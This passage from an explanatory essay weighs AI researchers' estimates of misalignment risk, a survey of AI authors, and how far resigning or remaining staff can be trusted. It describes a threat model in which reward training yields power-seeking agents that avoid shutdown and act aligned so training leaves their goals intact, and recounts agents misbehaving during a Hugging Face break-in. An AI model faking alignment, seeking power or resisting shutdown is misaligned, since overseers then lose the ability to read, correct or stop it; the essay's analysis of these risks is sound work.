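| Training by reward brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Seen so far only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Training by reward on long, real-world tasks produces an agent that seeks power | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and hardly encountered yet |

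If the three were independent, the 2024 figures would give a 32–43% chance that at least one proved catastrophic. He did not combine the figures himself, and the three probably overlap.

The last row is central to his argument. If a company trains a model to run a business and rewards it for the profit after a year, the training favours models that gather money and influence and avoid being switched off. A model with long-term goals of its own would then have a reason to act as if it were aligned, so that the training doesn't change those goals. Once it does that, the developers can no longer infer its goals from its rewards. When Hubinger wrote, companies had done little training of this kind. By July 2026 OpenAI had a model that could work alone for very long periods.

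Leike and Hubinger disagree less than their titles suggest. Leike concedes that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet superhuman, and that his team made little progress in 2025 on supervising tasks without clear right answers. Like Carlsmith, he thinks people only have to build a trustworthy AI researcher about as good as themselves. Hubinger supports that plan too, but he thinks people might have to solve some of the hard problems before they can trust such a researcher, and that a race might leave the AI too little time to finish its work.

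Other researchers have moved in Leike's direction, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Ryan Greenblatt, who puts the chance of an AI takeover at around 40%, thinks the risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety.

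All these judgements came before the summer of 2026. The Hugging Face break-in was the kind of failure that Hubinger had called easy, since anyone who read the agents' messages could see that they were misbehaving. OpenAI's staff saw the signs for two months and did not stop it. This weakens Garriga-Alonso's argument, because learning from failures requires a company to act on them. In September Hubinger wrote that "the speed of development is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

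The largest survey dates from late 2023 and covers AI researchers in general. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and few respondents would have seen an unreleased frontier model. The survey shows that concern about extinction is common among AI researchers, but it provides little evidence on whether the companies' safety work is succeeding.

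### How far staff opinion can be trusted

People who resign are not a random sample of staff. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and 200 of them think it is reckless. If 5% of those 200 resign with a public statement in a given year, and 0.5% of the other 800 do, the public hears from ten worried people and four contented ones. The worried are then about 71% of those who resign publicly, but only 20% of the staff. The contented ones also get less attention. Far fewer people have heard of Garriga-Alonso's departure than of Coxon's, which drew more than 125 million views on X.

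The people who stay are not a random sample either. Those who think the work is too dangerous may never apply, and those who remain often own shares. Anthropic's staff could check the value of their shares daily after the company went public on 19 November. An employee with most of his savings in one company has a strong motive to believe its safety plan will work, even if he is honest.

It therefore helps to consider what the speakers risked or gave up. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth, and Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested. Hubinger contradicted a reassuring account of his own employer. This makes insincerity unlikely, but sincere people can still be wrong about how a future model will behave. Leaving can also bring fame or a job with a competitor.

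Staff are most reliable about what they saw themselves, such as a refused request for chips, a gap in security or a threatening contract. Documents settled the dispute over OpenAI's contracts largely in the critics' favour. Outsiders have had no similar way to check what employees say about unreleased models. Representative Greg Casar wants the public to hear directly from the employees behind the Axios report, but testimony would again come from those most willing to speak.

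Embedded evaluators could do better if companies let them choose whom to interview. Under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, OpenAI selects the employees. Evaluators who could choose could confidentially ask 100 randomly selected safety staff the same questions about progress, resources and stopping, and publish only the totals. If nearly everyone answered, the results would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points.
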